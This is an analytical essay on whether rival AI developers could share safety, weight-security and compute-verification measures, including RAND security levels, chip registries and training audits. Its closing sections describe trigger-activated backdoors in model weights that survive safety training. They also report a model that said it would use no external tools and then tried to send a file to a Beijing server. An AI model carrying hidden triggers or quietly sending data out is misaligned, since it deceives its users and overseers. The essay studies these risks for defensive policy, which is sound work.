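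A shared safety measure can do harm if the recipient trusts it too much. The rival in the earlier worked example chooses a speed equal to 1 minus the danger it expects from each unit of speed. At a danger of 0.4 per unit, it chooses a speed of 0.6, and total danger is 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.24. If a donor gives it a measure that lowers the danger per unit to 0.3, and the rival understands this, it speeds up to 0.7 and total danger falls to 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21. If the rival instead believes the measure has lowered the danger per unit to 0.1, it speeds up to 0.9 and total danger rises to 0.3 × 0.9 = 0.27. A donor should therefore share the measure's failure rates along with the method, even though they may reveal where the donor's own models are vulnerable.

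Some measures are dependable enough to share with fewer warnings. Researchers know fairly well how to keep sexual images of children out of training data and how to detect them in model outputs. The main obstacle is that too few developers use the same methods. For AI agents, the better-established precautions come from ordinary computer security. For example, a developer can give an agent access only to the files and accounts it needs and keep a record of everything it does. These precautions do not depend on the agent being trustworthy, and sharing them reveals almost nothing about how the donor trains its models. They are less well established for large groups of agents working together.

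The researchers who met in Singapore thought that existing methods could have prevented many recent AI incidents. If they are right, a rival would benefit more from adopting known precautions than from learning a new technique, and the donor might help most by providing evidence that the precautions work and are affordable. The Soviet Union could install a lock on a weapon once and leave it there, but an AI developer has to reapply its precautions to every new model, usually while a competitor is about to release one.

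Waiting for better methods before sharing any would be risky. Hatz describes an argument by the philosopher Toby Ord, who studied how Soviet spies got secrets out of the Manhattan Project. Ord concludes that even AI laboratories as well guarded as Los Alamos would leak their key ideas and that rival teams would stay close behind the leader. A developer that put off safety work until it was about to build a very powerful system would then have little time to do it. A donor that put off helping would likewise leave its rival little time to learn, test and install the measure.

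## 2023 to 2026: Helping a rival protect its model weights

A developer can test and filter a model carefully and still lose control of it if someone steals the weights, because the thief can undo the safeguards. *Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024) reports one leak, and arguably two, of models among the most capable of their time. The models came from Meta and the French company Mistral.

Stealing model weights is attractive because training a model costs far more than running it. GPT-4 reportedly cost $78 million to train. RAND estimated that running a stolen model would cost less than half a cent per thousand tokens (words or parts of words). At that price, $78 million would pay for more than 15 trillion tokens.

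### The weaker vault

Suppose an American and a Chinese laboratory each have a model that could help someone make a biological weapon. In a given year, a criminal group has a 5 per cent chance of stealing the American copy and a 30 per cent chance of stealing the Chinese one. If the two thefts are independent, the group's chance of getting at least one copy is 1 − 0.95 × 0.7, or 33.5 per cent. The American laboratory could reduce this only to about 32 per cent by halving its own risk, but to about 19 per cent by helping the Chinese laboratory halve its risk instead.

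These numbers are invented, and the less secure laboratory might be the American one, in which case China would have the same reason to help. The benefit also depends on how many laboratories are poorly guarded. If there are a dozen and a donor helps one of them, a thief with time for only one attempt will pick another.

A third state could also steal the weights. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) argue that the great powers share an interest in keeping dangerous models from terrorists and small pariah states. They consider public release of a model worse than theft by a superpower, because public release could also give terrorists access.

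### Five levels of protection

RAND interviewed 32 experts from AI companies, government and the security industry, and sorted attackers into five classes, from amateurs with little money to the best-funded state hackers. It then described five security levels, each meant to stop one class of attacker. *Security*, a talk published by the research group FAR.AI, describes level 1 as protection against amateurs and level 3 as protection against criminal syndicates or disloyal employees. A laboratory at level 5 should be able to withstand a leading state that has made it a priority target.

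RAND estimated that an amateur attacker would have less than a 20 per cent chance of finding and exploiting an existing flaw in a model's software, while the most capable state would have more than an 80 per cent chance.

RAND's priority measures included keeping all copies of the weights on a few monitored systems, letting fewer people use them, and paying outsiders to attack the defences. In May 2024 none of the priority measures was in wide use, though RAND thought developers could adopt them all within a year.

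The size of the weights helps the defender. Suppose a model takes up 2 terabytes and the developer limits the outbound connection to 1 megabyte a second. Copying the model would take about 23 days, which gives the defender time to notice. A 2-megabyte description of how the model works could be sent in two seconds, or an engineer could carry it out in memory. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) proposes a separate set of five levels for such know-how, which someone can give away in a brief conversation.

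Some developers have used the levels in their own plans. Google DeepMind's safety framework recommends protection at roughly levels 2 to 4, depending on what a model can do, with about level 4 for AI that does AI research with almost no human involvement. AI Lab Watch reviewed such plans and found no details that made them credible.

Developers' security is still well short of the upper levels. The Financial Times reported on 4 December 2026 that OpenAI and Anthropic were at or just below level 3, according to Daily Sabah's *OpenAI, Anthropic models vulnerable to state-backed hackers*. Anthropic had acknowledged in August that its security could not stop sophisticated insiders or the most advanced state hackers. It said no leading developer had reached the necessary level, as The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers* (2026) notes.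 The Financial Times report gave no evidence that Chinese hackers had stolen either company's models.

Better security slows a developer down. According to ynet's Hebrew report *חשש בארה"ב*, Anthropic said it had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks, moved dozens of employees to security work and restricted the use of its development computers. A rival would face similar delays and demands on its staff and computers, so it may welcome a donor's advice less than money or equipment that makes the work cheaper.

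Level 5 is further off, partly because a developer has to plan buildings and hardware years ahead. More than 50 participants, including AI companies, chip suppliers and national security officials, are helping to write a standard for it, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*.

All this limits what an American company could offer. It can teach a rival from experience how to reach the lower security levels, but it has not reached the upper ones. Intelligence agencies hold much of the knowledge needed for those. Brianna Rosen, a former White House official who has studied both companies' security, wants the government to give American developers classified threat assessments, but it would be very unlikely to share them with Chinese developers.

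### Help that leaves both vaults shut

The simplest form of help is already available. RAND has published its security levels and the first public recommendations for stopping the most capable states from stealing model weights, and a Chinese laboratory can download them. As with McNaughton's 1962 speech about the PAL, the donor needed no agreement and cannot know who follows the advice.

Rivals could also write standards together. Bucknall and colleagues suggest joint research on encryption designed for very large sets of model weights, and common specifications for hardware security modules. They cite international standards for cryptographic equipment as a precedent, since countries agreed on what the equipment must do and each then built its own.

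A hardware security module is a tamper-resistant device that holds the keys to encrypted files. A developer could encrypt its weights and set the module to release the key only to approved computers and with the agreement of two employees, much as two people once each held half of a PAL's combination. A specification would define which commands the module must accept and how it must respond if someone opens the case. Each country could then make its own modules, so neither would have to trust a device from the other.

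Such a standard would need to allow for changes in encryption. In early December 2026 the National Security Agency (NSA) warned that discoveries by leading AI companies posed a significant threat to encryption, though not an immediate and widespread one. If the two sides tied their standard to one encryption method and an AI system broke it, both sides' model weights would lose that protection at the same time.

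Threat warnings require more contact. If an American company discovered that a criminal group was attacking AI laboratories through a flaw in widely used software, it could tell Chinese developers about the flaw and how to fix it. It would not have to describe its own defences, though the warning might reveal how it had detected the group. Sun Chenghao, a researcher at Tsinghua University in Beijing, told The Straits Times that the incident notification system proposed in September 2026 requires both sides only to recognise shared vulnerabilities, not to trust each other first. A warning about stolen weights could go through the same system.

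Outside checks could show whether a developer's security has improved. Bucknall and colleagues suggest that third parties could verify this security without access to the developer's weights, and cite nuclear inspections as a precedent. For example, the developer could use the defences that protect its model to protect a file of random numbers of the same size. Professional testers would then try to steal the file and report only which security level the developer had reached.

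The testers would still learn where the defences were weak, so the laboratory would have to choose them carefully, and its rival might then doubt the result because the laboratory had picked the testers. A pass would also show only that these particular testers had failed to get through the defences. RAND meant its security levels as guidelines and warned against treating them as requirements or as part of a compliance scheme.

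### The donor's spies

A rival's poor security helps the donor's intelligence services learn how capable the rival's models are and what it plans to do with them. An American expert who helped a Chinese laboratory fix a flaw might end access that American spies were using. The expert probably would not know, because the agencies have little reason to tell companies which flaws they rely on.

Securing a project's model weights does not protect its staff's messages and plans, from which spies can learn a lot about its progress. RAND's estimates also suggest that defences that stop criminals may fail against a leading state. A donor could therefore help a rival reach RAND's security level 3 and still expect its own intelligence agencies to get in.

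Hendrycks and colleagues recommend a similar standard for American companies, with security strong enough to stop well-funded terrorists and employees who want to publish the weights on principle, but not a superpower. They think security that could stop a superpower would take years of extreme effort and drive away foreign researchers. They write that Chinese nationals make up more than a tenth of the researchers at most American AI companies.

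An American rival's security help would leave a Chinese laboratory better off, even if the laboratory objected that the rival could still get past the new protections. American spies could presumably get past the old ones too, and the laboratory could add stronger protection of its own. The donor would lose some intelligence by fixing flaws that are useful to both spies and criminals. Fixing them may still be worthwhile, because laboratories in both countries use much of the same software and Chinese spies could exploit the same flaws in American systems.

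### Deterrence by sabotage

Hendrycks and colleagues also propose a form of deterrence that depends on rivals staying vulnerable, called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. If one state tries to build a superintelligence on its own, its rivals are in danger whether it keeps control of the system or loses it. They therefore have reason to sabotage the project, starting with covert interference and escalating to missile strikes on data centres if necessary. A state that expects sabotage has less reason to start such a project.

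On this view, helping a rival protect its AI projects is the same mistake as giving it a missile shield. The United States and the Soviet Union limited missile defences by treaty in 1972 so that each would remain exposed to retaliation. Hendrycks and colleagues want states to reach similar understandings not to fortify their data centres.

The effect of security help on the deterrent depends on how strong the deterrent was to begin with. Suppose a state would gain 10 from completing its project and lose 10 if a rival wrecked it. It goes ahead only if the chance of sabotage is below 50 per cent. Help that cuts the chance from 80 to 60 per cent doesn't change the state's decision, but help that cuts it to 40 per cent leads the state to go ahead.

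The donor can also choose measures that do more against theft than against sabotage. A limit on how fast data can leave a building makes weights harder to steal but does not protect the building's power supply. Some measures, such as checks on employees, protect against both, because an employee could damage a training run as well as copy the resulting weights. Hendrycks and colleagues themselves want China to guard its AI chips against smugglers and cite the Nunn-Lugar programme as a precedent, so their theory does not rule out all security help to a rival.

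Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum doubt that the deterrent would be stable. If projects became hard to sabotage covertly, only the threat of missile strikes would remain. This could happen without foreign help, because developers already have commercial reasons to improve their security. That possibility is a reason not to base long-term policy on rivals' weak security, but a donor that helped a rival reach the highest security levels could lead to missile threats sooner.

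American efforts to reach level 5 pose the same problem for this form of deterrence, which depends on both sides being vulnerable to sabotage. If American laboratories become very hard to sabotage while Chinese ones stay exposed, Beijing has more reason to fear an American project. Anyone who takes this deterrence seriously has at least as much reason to worry about America's own defences as about its help to China.

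### When the developer publishes the weights

Many leading Chinese developers release their models' weights, a prominent example being Moonshot's Kimi K3. RAND left published models out of its study because guarding one copy is pointless once anyone can download another. Someone who steals such a model before its release gains, at most, earlier access to it.

Help with security would become much more valuable if a Chinese developer trained a model that it, or its government, considered too dangerous to publish. Hendrycks and colleagues propose an international ban on releasing the weights of models that match expert virologists. A developer that followed the ban would immediately need strong security for its weights. RAND thought the first measures would take up to a year, and two and a half years later the two best-known American developers had still not fully reached level 3. A donor that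 waited for the ban before offering help would therefore probably be too late.

Good security for model weights might also make a ban on publishing them easier to accept. A laboratory that expects thieves to leak its model anyway loses less by publishing it, and publication can bring it credit and customers.

Closing every model would not necessarily be an improvement, however. When OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face in July 2026, safeguards on advanced closed models misclassified some of Hugging Face's investigative work as an attack and blocked it. The company used open models instead, according to CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight*. More than 70 companies, including Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, signed a letter that month urging policymakers not to prohibit open weights.

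Published weights also make some cooperation easier. In an article for The Wire China, Kristy Loke and Stephen Casper point out that researchers anywhere can inspect an open model and check whether it meets a standard, so neither country has to trust the other's report. They propose a joint technical group to write standards for high-risk open models. This would help with safety more than security, but safety help is probably more useful to a laboratory that publishes everything.

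### The distillation dispute

Accusations of distillation, first made by American companies, make it hard for the US government to justify helping Chinese laboratories. OpenAI and Microsoft accused DeepSeek of distilling ChatGPT soon after DeepSeek released its R1 model in January 2025, and Anthropic accused three Chinese firms of distillation attacks in February 2026.

Semafor's *US AI firms team up in bid to counter Chinese ‘distillation’* (2026) reports that in April 2026 OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were sharing information to detect Chinese attempts at distillation. They worked through the Frontier Model Forum, a non-profit they had founded with Microsoft, and competition law made them cautious about how much to share, as FDD's *The American AI Sector Bands Together To Stop Chinese Theft* (2026) explains. The arrangement shows that competitors can help one another with security, but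 these companies are under the same government and, in this case, faced the same opponent.

The White House took up the complaint later that month, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). Its science adviser, Michael Kratsios, sent federal agencies a memo in which he accused mostly China-based actors of using proxy accounts to avoid detection while they extracted capabilities from American models.

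On 8 September the NSA, the FBI and the American cybersecurity agency CISA published an advisory in which they said DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai had extracted billions of tokens from American models since at least late 2024. The agencies judged that the Chinese government was probably aware of this, according to MeriTalk's *CISA, NSA, FBI Warn Chinese AI Firms Are Targeting US Models*. They accepted that distillation is a legitimate technique but warned that better Chinese models could strengthen China's military and its cyberattacks, The Tribune's *US NSA and other agencies warn China AI firms copying capabilities* reports.

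China's Commerce Ministry replied the next day. It called distillation a common and neutral practice, said that American firms had distilled Chinese models too, and accused Washington of trying to preserve a monopoly on computing power. It threatened countermeasures if the United States used the issue to suppress Chinese firms, but said it was still willing to hold talks on AI, according to Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms* (2026). The ministry also objected to security agencies intervening in ordinary commerce, according to The National Law Review's *China’s Commerce Ministry Rejects U.S. Accusations of “Industrial-Scale” AI Distillation* (2026).

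The charge of a double standard has some support. *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (Tom's Hardware, 2026) reports a South China Morning Post claim that Thinking Machines, an American company, used Kimi K2.5 and other models to generate early training data. But the cases differ somewhat, because Moonshot had published the weights of Kimi K2.5, whereas the American companies keep theirs private and try to block distillation.

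Distillation does not require a model's weights, so helping a Chinese firm protect its own weights would not help it distil Claude or GPT. If the American accusation of distillation is correct, the case for protecting those weights is stronger, because a thief who stole a Chinese laboratory's weights could get abilities that American companies had developed.

This argument would be hard to make in Congress, where an opponent could say that the government was paying to protect stolen property. American companies would also hesitate. To warn Moonshot about a criminal group, they might have to reveal how they detect suspicious accounts, and Moonshot could use that knowledge to hide its own accounts.

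Chinese laboratories also have a new reason for distrust. The September advisory recommended that American companies subtly alter their models' answers when they suspect malicious distillation, to make the answers less useful for training. This is a reasonable defence against copying, but Chinese engineers who read the advisory will wonder whether American security advice may also have been made subtly worse.

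Public standards avoid some of these problems. American developers need better security themselves, so an American official can support a standard for hardware security modules without proposing aid to anyone. A Chinese laboratory can have its own engineers examine every line before adopting it. An offer to send American security experts to Moonshot would have neither advantage.

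## 2023 to 2026: Counting a rival's chips, training runs and model copies

Better security makes the theft of model weights less likely, but it does not show whether a theft has already happened. Nuclear site operators check for theft by keeping accounts of their plutonium. Similar accounts for AI could cover chips, training compute and copies of models. An inspector can check chips against a list of serial numbers and estimate training compute from the number of chips and how long they ran, but copies of a model are much harder to count.

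### Why model weights resist accounting

Counting a laboratory's files of model weights does not reveal whether somebody has copied one, because copying leaves the original in place. A laboratory that starts the year with one file, receives none and sends none out will still have one at the end, even if somebody copied it in June. Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, proposed an early and detailed scheme for checking AI training but left this problem aside, accepting that people could copy a trained model's weights undetectably and then run the model on consumer hardware.

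A laboratory can list the copies it has authorised. It can also record a hash of the weights, a short string calculated from the file, so that investigators who find a stray copy can identify the model. Neither record shows whether other unauthorised copies exist. The closest substitute for a nuclear site's figure for missing material is a record of how much data left the building, which must already be running when the theft happens. A nuclear site that recovers all its stolen plutonium knows that none is still missing, but a laboratory that recovers a stolen disk doesn't know how many times the weights were copied.

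Most proposals therefore try to track how models are made. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) compares the resources that developers need. Datasets and algorithms are hard to track because they take up little space, and electricity and water are hard to track because many other industries use them. Advanced AI chips are easier to track because they are specialised and the thousands needed for a large training run take up a lot of space. Counting chips can show whether a rival could have trained a dangerous model, but not who has a copy of it now.

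### Listing the chips

The simplest proposal is a chip registry. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025), owners tell a central regulator which chips they have and where, and each sale updates the entry. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) proposes that inspectors compare the entries with factory output logs, customs papers and large users' purchase records. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) adds a unique ID for each chip and random audits.

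New chips are fairly easy to follow because few companies make them. Belfield notes that each controlled nuclear item has between 6 and 59 manufacturers worldwide, while many steps in the AI supply chain have only one to three. But an American inspector would depend on Chinese records for chips that Huawei designs and Chinese factories make.

Chips already in use are a bigger problem. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) estimates that there are 20.2 million frontier AI chips in the world. Public sources link 15.7 million of them to the company that owns them, but only 15 per cent to a particular building. A government could probably locate more, because the search behind the 15 per cent figure covered only large sites. Even so, the first entries in any registry would depend heavily on what owners chose to declare.

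A registry that covered only the best-known AI laboratories would probably miss most of the world's AI chips. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, estimates that the best-resourced American developers together probably still use less than half of the world's AI compute.

Knowing who owns a chip also does not reveal who is using it. Chinese companies rent computing power from data centres in Southeast Asia, for example. In November 2026 the United States began requiring overseas data centres that serve companies in China and several other countries to identify their end users, according to Global News' *Trump administration moves to block Chinese remote access to U.S. AI tech*. The rule gives Washington some information about Chinese AI without Beijing's consent. Beijing called the rule economic coercion and may now be less willing to supply the rest.

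### From chips to training compute

Once inspectors know how many chips a developer has, they can estimate how much training it could have done. Take a developer with 100,000 chips, each capable of 10^15 operations a second, roughly the speed Shavit assumes for Nvidia's H100. The developer gets 40 per cent of that speed in practice, partly because chips spend time waiting for data, and runs them for 90 days, or 7,776,000 seconds:

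100,000 × 10^15 × 0.4 × 7,776,000 ≈ 3.1 × 10^26 operations

Inspectors can easily check the number of chips and days, but not the 40 per cent utilisation. Baker and colleagues report that utilisation varies from below 1 per cent to around 90 per cent, depending on the task, hardware and software. If inspectors know it only to within 5 percentage points, their estimate of the total could be off by about 3.9 × 10^25 operations in either direction. That margin is almost four times the size of a 10^25-operation training run, so it could hide one.

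How precise the estimate has to be depends on the size of run that the inspectors want to notice:

| Size of run (operations) | Share of these chips' full capacity over 90 days | A rule at this level |
|---|---|---|
| 10^24 | 0.13% | The strictest ban among the proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare |
| 10^25 | 1.3% | Extra duties under the European Union's AI Act |
| 10^26 | 13% | An American reporting order of 2023, revoked in 2025 |
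| 10^27 | 129%, so impossible | Two other proposed bans |

Inspectors who could estimate a developer's use of its chips to within 5 percentage points would detect an undeclared training run of 10^26 operations but not one of 10^25. To detect the smaller run, they would need an estimate accurate to within about 1.3 points.

Baker and colleagues describe three ways to do better, all of which start from the developer's declaration of what it ran. The first compares the declared work with the time the chips were running, which can be measured with electricity meters. In the example, 100,000 chips ran for a total of 216 million chip-hours. Suppose the developer declares one training run of 2.8 × 10^26 operations. If the inspectors assume 40 per cent efficiency, that run accounts for about 194 million chip-hours and leaves 22 million, enough for another run of about 3.1 × 10^25 operations. But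 an honest developer working at 36 per cent efficiency would have needed all 216 million chip-hours for the declared run. The inspectors would therefore need a way to ask for an explanation before making an accusation, and Baker and colleagues point to the standing commissions that arms control agreements have used for this.

The second way is to measure the electricity the chips draw and convert it into a number of operations. The conversion is difficult because the energy used per operation depends on the task, the cooling and the chip's clock speed. During training, chips also repeat some calculations instead of storing the results, so they perform more operations than training strictly requires.

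The third way is to check whether the pattern of electricity use over time fits the declared work. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, tested this on a single Nvidia H200 chip with a sensor clamped to its power supply. A program trained on recordings of permitted work flagged anything different. It caught all 188 episodes of undeclared training on the test day, typically within three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work. Kimpson also summarises two other studies from 2026 that distinguished training from other work with 97 and 98 per cent accuracy.

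These results are promising for a method that works from outside the chip, but the model in Kimpson's test had only 168 million parameters, or adjustable numbers, far fewer than a frontier model. One false alarm is too few to estimate a rate reliably, but if 100,000 chips each raised one every 8.8 hours, inspectors would face about 270,000 a day. They would also need a complete, unfalsified recording of the permitted work. Even if they could perfectly distinguish training from other uses, they still would not know for certain what a developer was doing, because developers now use finished models to write training data for new ones.

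### Checking that the declared work is real

Meters cannot show whether a training run took place as declared. Shavit's scheme addresses this by linking each chip to a record of the training. At random moments, perhaps once every ten days, the chip's built-in software copies the part of the model held in the chip's memory and records a hash of it. The developer keeps a training log containing the data, settings and intermediate versions of the model. Inspectors later pick chips at random, check their serial numbers, look for tampering and read the hashes. The developer then has to produce a log that leads to the hashed weights.

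Shavit estimated how many inspections it would take to catch a training run of about 10^25 operations anywhere in the world within 30 days of its end. He assumed there were 10 million chips, each three times as fast as an H100. Such a run would occupy about 1,300 of them, or one in 7,800, for 30 days. Inspectors checking chips at random would need about 18,000 checks to have a 90 per cent chance of finding at least one used in the run. With an allowance for chips that happened to save nothing, this comes to about 232,000 checks a year. If each inspector can manage 1,000 checks a year, 232 inspectors would be enough, fewer than the 280 that the IAEA had in 2021. The world now has about twice as many chips as he assumed, which would roughly double the number of inspectors needed.

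The estimate is encouraging, but it depends on every chip having the logging software and the hardware to protect it. Many older chips lack that hardware. Shavit also expected to exempt some chips used for other work, such as climate modelling, so his guarantee covers only the chips inspectors are allowed to monitor.

Re-running a whole training log would take as much computing as the original training, so inspectors would re-run samples. Suppose a log has 10,000 segments and 5 per cent of them are false. Re-running 100 segments at random takes about 1 per cent of the original computing and has a 99.4 per cent chance of including at least one false segment. Recognising a false segment is harder, because even an honest log may not reproduce exactly. Computers round numbers as they calculate, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different answer. Developers can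 prevent much of this variation by fixing the order of calculations. Google DeepMind trained its first Gemini model on fully repeatable computing infrastructure.

The inspectors also need somewhere to re-run the log without learning the developer's secrets. Baker and colleagues suggest a small "trusted cluster". The inspectors would supply and secure the computers, while the developer would control the room around them and everything that leaves it. The cluster could report only a yes or a no, like the information barriers that American and Russian engineers built for inspecting plutonium.

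Signed usage records would reduce the need to trust a developer's account of what it ran. In one version, the chip itself signs a certificate stating which code and data produced a model, and a limited form of this already exists as open-source software. This could be the most precise method because the certificate comes directly from the chip that did the calculations, but it is only as trustworthy as that chip. Intel reported 55 flaws in 2024 in its own and its competitor AMD's security technologies for this kind of task. Manufacturers usually cannot repair a hardware flaw after a chip leaves the factory, and Baker and colleagues calculate that replacing 4 million H100s would cost $120 billion.

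*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) proposes a device that, without relying on the chip, records a hash of all data entering or leaving a data centre. The inspector receives only the hashes but can later select some and require the operator to send the matching data to a private checking facility. If 0.1 per cent of the records are false, 3,200 random checks have a 96 per cent chance of catching at least one, however many records there are. A splitter in the optical cable lets the operator see exactly what the inspector receives, so neither side has to trust a processor that the other made.

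So far this is only a design. Cankaya and colleagues expect a demonstration device to cost about as much as a small team of engineers for a few months, which almost any donor could afford. Guards or cameras would have to confirm that all traffic passes through it. A laboratory could presumably also search the same records for signs that its weights had leaked. None of these proposals comes much closer to accounting for copies.

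Chips with a built-in meter for counting operations will take longer. One proposed design would take up less than 1 per cent of an H100, but Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, judges that such meters still need research, and cites an estimate of 18 months to 4 years to develop them and another 4 years for the chips to become widespread. If work began now, the chips would become widespread between mid-2032 and the end of 2034. Ansari considers cloud companies' billing records and rough monitoring of power use ready today. Whistleblower programmes and staff interviews also need little new technology, though nobody knows how well they would work against a determined government.

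A different approach, the zero-knowledge proof, uses cryptography to convince a checker that a statement is true without revealing anything else. In principle, a developer could prove that it had followed the rules throughout a training run while keeping its data and weights secret. Liang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *zkLLMPoT*, consider this impractical for large language models because it takes too much computation. They instead have the developer commit to a finished model and prove how well it scores on a set of test sequences. For the operations they measured, a proof took 41 to 59 seconds for models with 1.1 to 1.5 billion parameters and 131 seconds for one with 13 billion. Checking it took less than half a second. Such a proof can supplement a compute account but not replace it, because it shows how a model performs on the chosen test, not how much compute went into it.

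### A limit that has to move both ways

Even a perfect count of operations would be useful only if it helped indicate how dangerous a model is. Regulators have used training compute as a warning sign because they can estimate it before training, but often learn what a model can do only afterward.

As computing gets cheaper, more models pass any fixed limit. Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, forecast that between 103 and 306 models will have been trained with more than 10^25 operations by the end of 2028. Epoch AI concludes that regulators will have to either oversee many models or raise the limit over time.

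Better algorithms are a reason to lower the limit. Suppose a dangerous ability takes 10^26 operations to reach today, and the requirement falls sixfold each year. After one year it is about 1.7 × 10^25, less than half of the uncertainty in the earlier example. After two years it is about 2.8 × 10^24, and inspectors would need to measure the utilization of those 100,000 chips to within about 0.4 percentage points. By then, a limit high enough to cover only a few developers would miss training runs that could produce the dangerous ability.

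Counts of training computation are also becoming less complete. Epoch AI notes that the first stage of training, in which a model learns from a very large collection of data, once accounted for 90 to 99 per cent of the total. Developers now rely much more on distillation, artificial training data and further training in reasoning, which current rules often leave out. Distillation is a particular problem between the United States and China, because a Chinese model trained on an American model's answers could have a modest compute figure even though much of its ability came from computation in American data centres.

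According to Koopmanschap and Barten, detecting undeclared sites becomes impractical first as limits fall, because smaller sites are harder to tell apart from ordinary buildings. Tracking new chips from the factory and monitoring known data centres should remain fairly effective, since inspectors can follow each chip individually.

Compute accounts are therefore most useful for the largest training runs, where new abilities are most likely to appear first and the equipment is hardest to overlook. A government can use them to decide which models to test, but a low compute figure is weak evidence that a model is safe.

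### What a donor could offer, and what the account would reveal

American specialists shared their methods of nuclear accounting with both Russia and China, but they have less experience to offer in AI. Ansari finds that the European Union, Britain and the American order of 2023 all relied on figures that companies reported themselves, with no independent technical check.

A donor could still share a common format for chip registries, designs for power sensors and software for choosing random samples. It could also train the recipient's inspectors to do the counting themselves. The recipient would benefit even if it kept the results secret, because a government can't make its companies guard a dangerous model if it doesn't know which of them can train one.

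Advice on efficiency is riskier for the donor. If inspectors assume more efficient training than an honest developer achieves, the developer may be unable to explain all its chip-hours. Baker and colleagues therefore suggest helping such developers reach the assumed level. In the earlier example, raising use from 36 to 40 per cent would give the developer 11 per cent more training from the same chips. Baker and colleagues accept that this transfers technology but think the possible gain is limited, because many developers already reach about 50 per cent in training. A donor worried about a close rival might prefer a less precise account.

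An honest account would reveal a good deal about the recipient. The number of chips would show how well American export controls were working, and a hostile state could use their locations to choose targets for an attack. A change in the number of chips used for training rather than for serving customers could reveal when a new model was coming, and the efficiency figures would show how skilled the engineers were.

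The most awkward entries would be chips that reached China despite the American export ban. A Chinese company that listed them would give the US government evidence against its suppliers, but omitting them would make the opening inventory false. To get an accurate list, a donor might have to promise not to punish anyone for what was on it, and Congress would probably resist that. The two governments could avoid some of these problems by exchanging only totals, or a yes-or-no answer on whether any training run had passed an agreed size, but someone would still have to check the detailed records.

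Chinese experts have begun to work on these questions with Western ones. *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 24 November 2026) argues that verification could widen the range of cross-border risks on which the two countries can cooperate. Its Chinese and Western authors, who include Jeffrey Ding, do not speak for their governments, but a method that experts from both countries helped design would be easier to propose than one that either side designed alone.

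## 2024 to 2026: Checking that help hides no back door and is not misused

Even if American and Chinese experts design a method together, someone has to supply the code or hardware it runs on. Each side would want to check the help for itself, and in 2026 both countries had new reasons to be suspicious.

### A tool that reported home

On 8 July 2026 China's National Vulnerability Database, a platform run by the industry ministry, warned of a "security backdoor" in Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. Global Times' *China issues warning over backdoor security risks in Anthropic's AI coding tool* reports that the platform found the tool could send a user's region and identity identifiers to remote servers without consent. The platform told Chinese users to uninstall versions 2.1.91 to 2.1.196 or upgrade to a version without that code.

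Anthropic had put the code there deliberately. One of its engineers, Thariq Shihipar, wrote that it was an experiment to stop unauthorised resellers and protect against distillation, and that the company had been meaning to remove it (CBS News, *China warns of "security backdoor" in Anthropic AI coding tool*). The company also said it had never authorised anyone in China to use Claude Code (Chow, 2026, *Anthropic hits back after China warns of Claude Code ‘backdoor’ risks*). According to Huang (*China Says It Has Found Security Vulnerabilities in Anthropic’s Claude Code*), the experiment began in March but became public only around the start of July, through a Reddit post.

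Claude Code was a commercial product that Chinese developers reached through foreign proxies, so nobody had offered it to them as help. But the same dispute could easily arise over donated software. An American company that gave a Chinese laboratory a monitoring tool might want the tool to report whether the laboratory was using it to distil American models. The laboratory would call that a back door, so the donor would have to disclose any such function beforehand or leave it out.

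American officials have similar worries about Chinese software. In July, two U.S. House committees were investigating American companies that build on Chinese models, according to *China and the US now warn against each other's AI* (Constantin, 2026). *Alibaba's AI model tried to 'secretly' reach China server* (The Indian Express) reports that in October the Department of Homeland Security ordered civilian agencies to remove DeepSeek's products from their systems.

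### Back door or bad habit?

A skilled engineer can find a reporting function by reading a program's code or watching its network traffic. A donated model, such as one that supervises AI agents, is harder to check. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) explains that an attacker can tamper with either a model's code or its weights. Malware scanners look for malicious code, but nobody can simply read the weights. Training can leave a back door in them that makes the model misbehave only when it meets a trigger, such as a particular phrase, so the model behaves normally in tests that don't include the trigger. Anthropic had earlier found that several kinds of safety training failed to remove such behaviour.

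It can be hard to tell whether a model's odd behaviour is a back door. In October 2026 the Canadian company Cohere asked an open Alibaba model, Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, to write a rule for detecting malicious downloads. The model wrote in its reasoning that it would use no external tools, but then tried to send a short test file to an Alibaba server in Beijing. The attempt failed because Cohere's test environment had no internet connection.

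Cohere could not establish whether anyone had intended Alibaba's model to try to send data to a Beijing server, according to IBTimes UK's *Alibaba AI Model Secretly Tried To Send Data To Beijing Server*. Alibaba probably trained the model on thousands of simulated tasks. If those tasks routinely stored files on Alibaba's servers, the model could have learned to save files there by default. Critics complained that Cohere had steered the model in follow-up tests by supplying the beginning of a network command. Cohere replied that the model had made the original attempt without this help, and it published its records.

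Cohere saw the behaviour in fewer than one in 100,000 of the model's actions. Even at one in 100,000, a recipient that watched 10,000 actions would have a 90 per cent chance of seeing nothing wrong. It would need to watch about 300,000 to have a 95 per cent chance of seeing the behaviour at least once. Yet a service that performed 10 million actions a week could expect 100 such attempts in that time. A recipient can protect its data with less effort by running donated models on computers that cannot reach the internet, which works whether the behaviour was planted or unintended.

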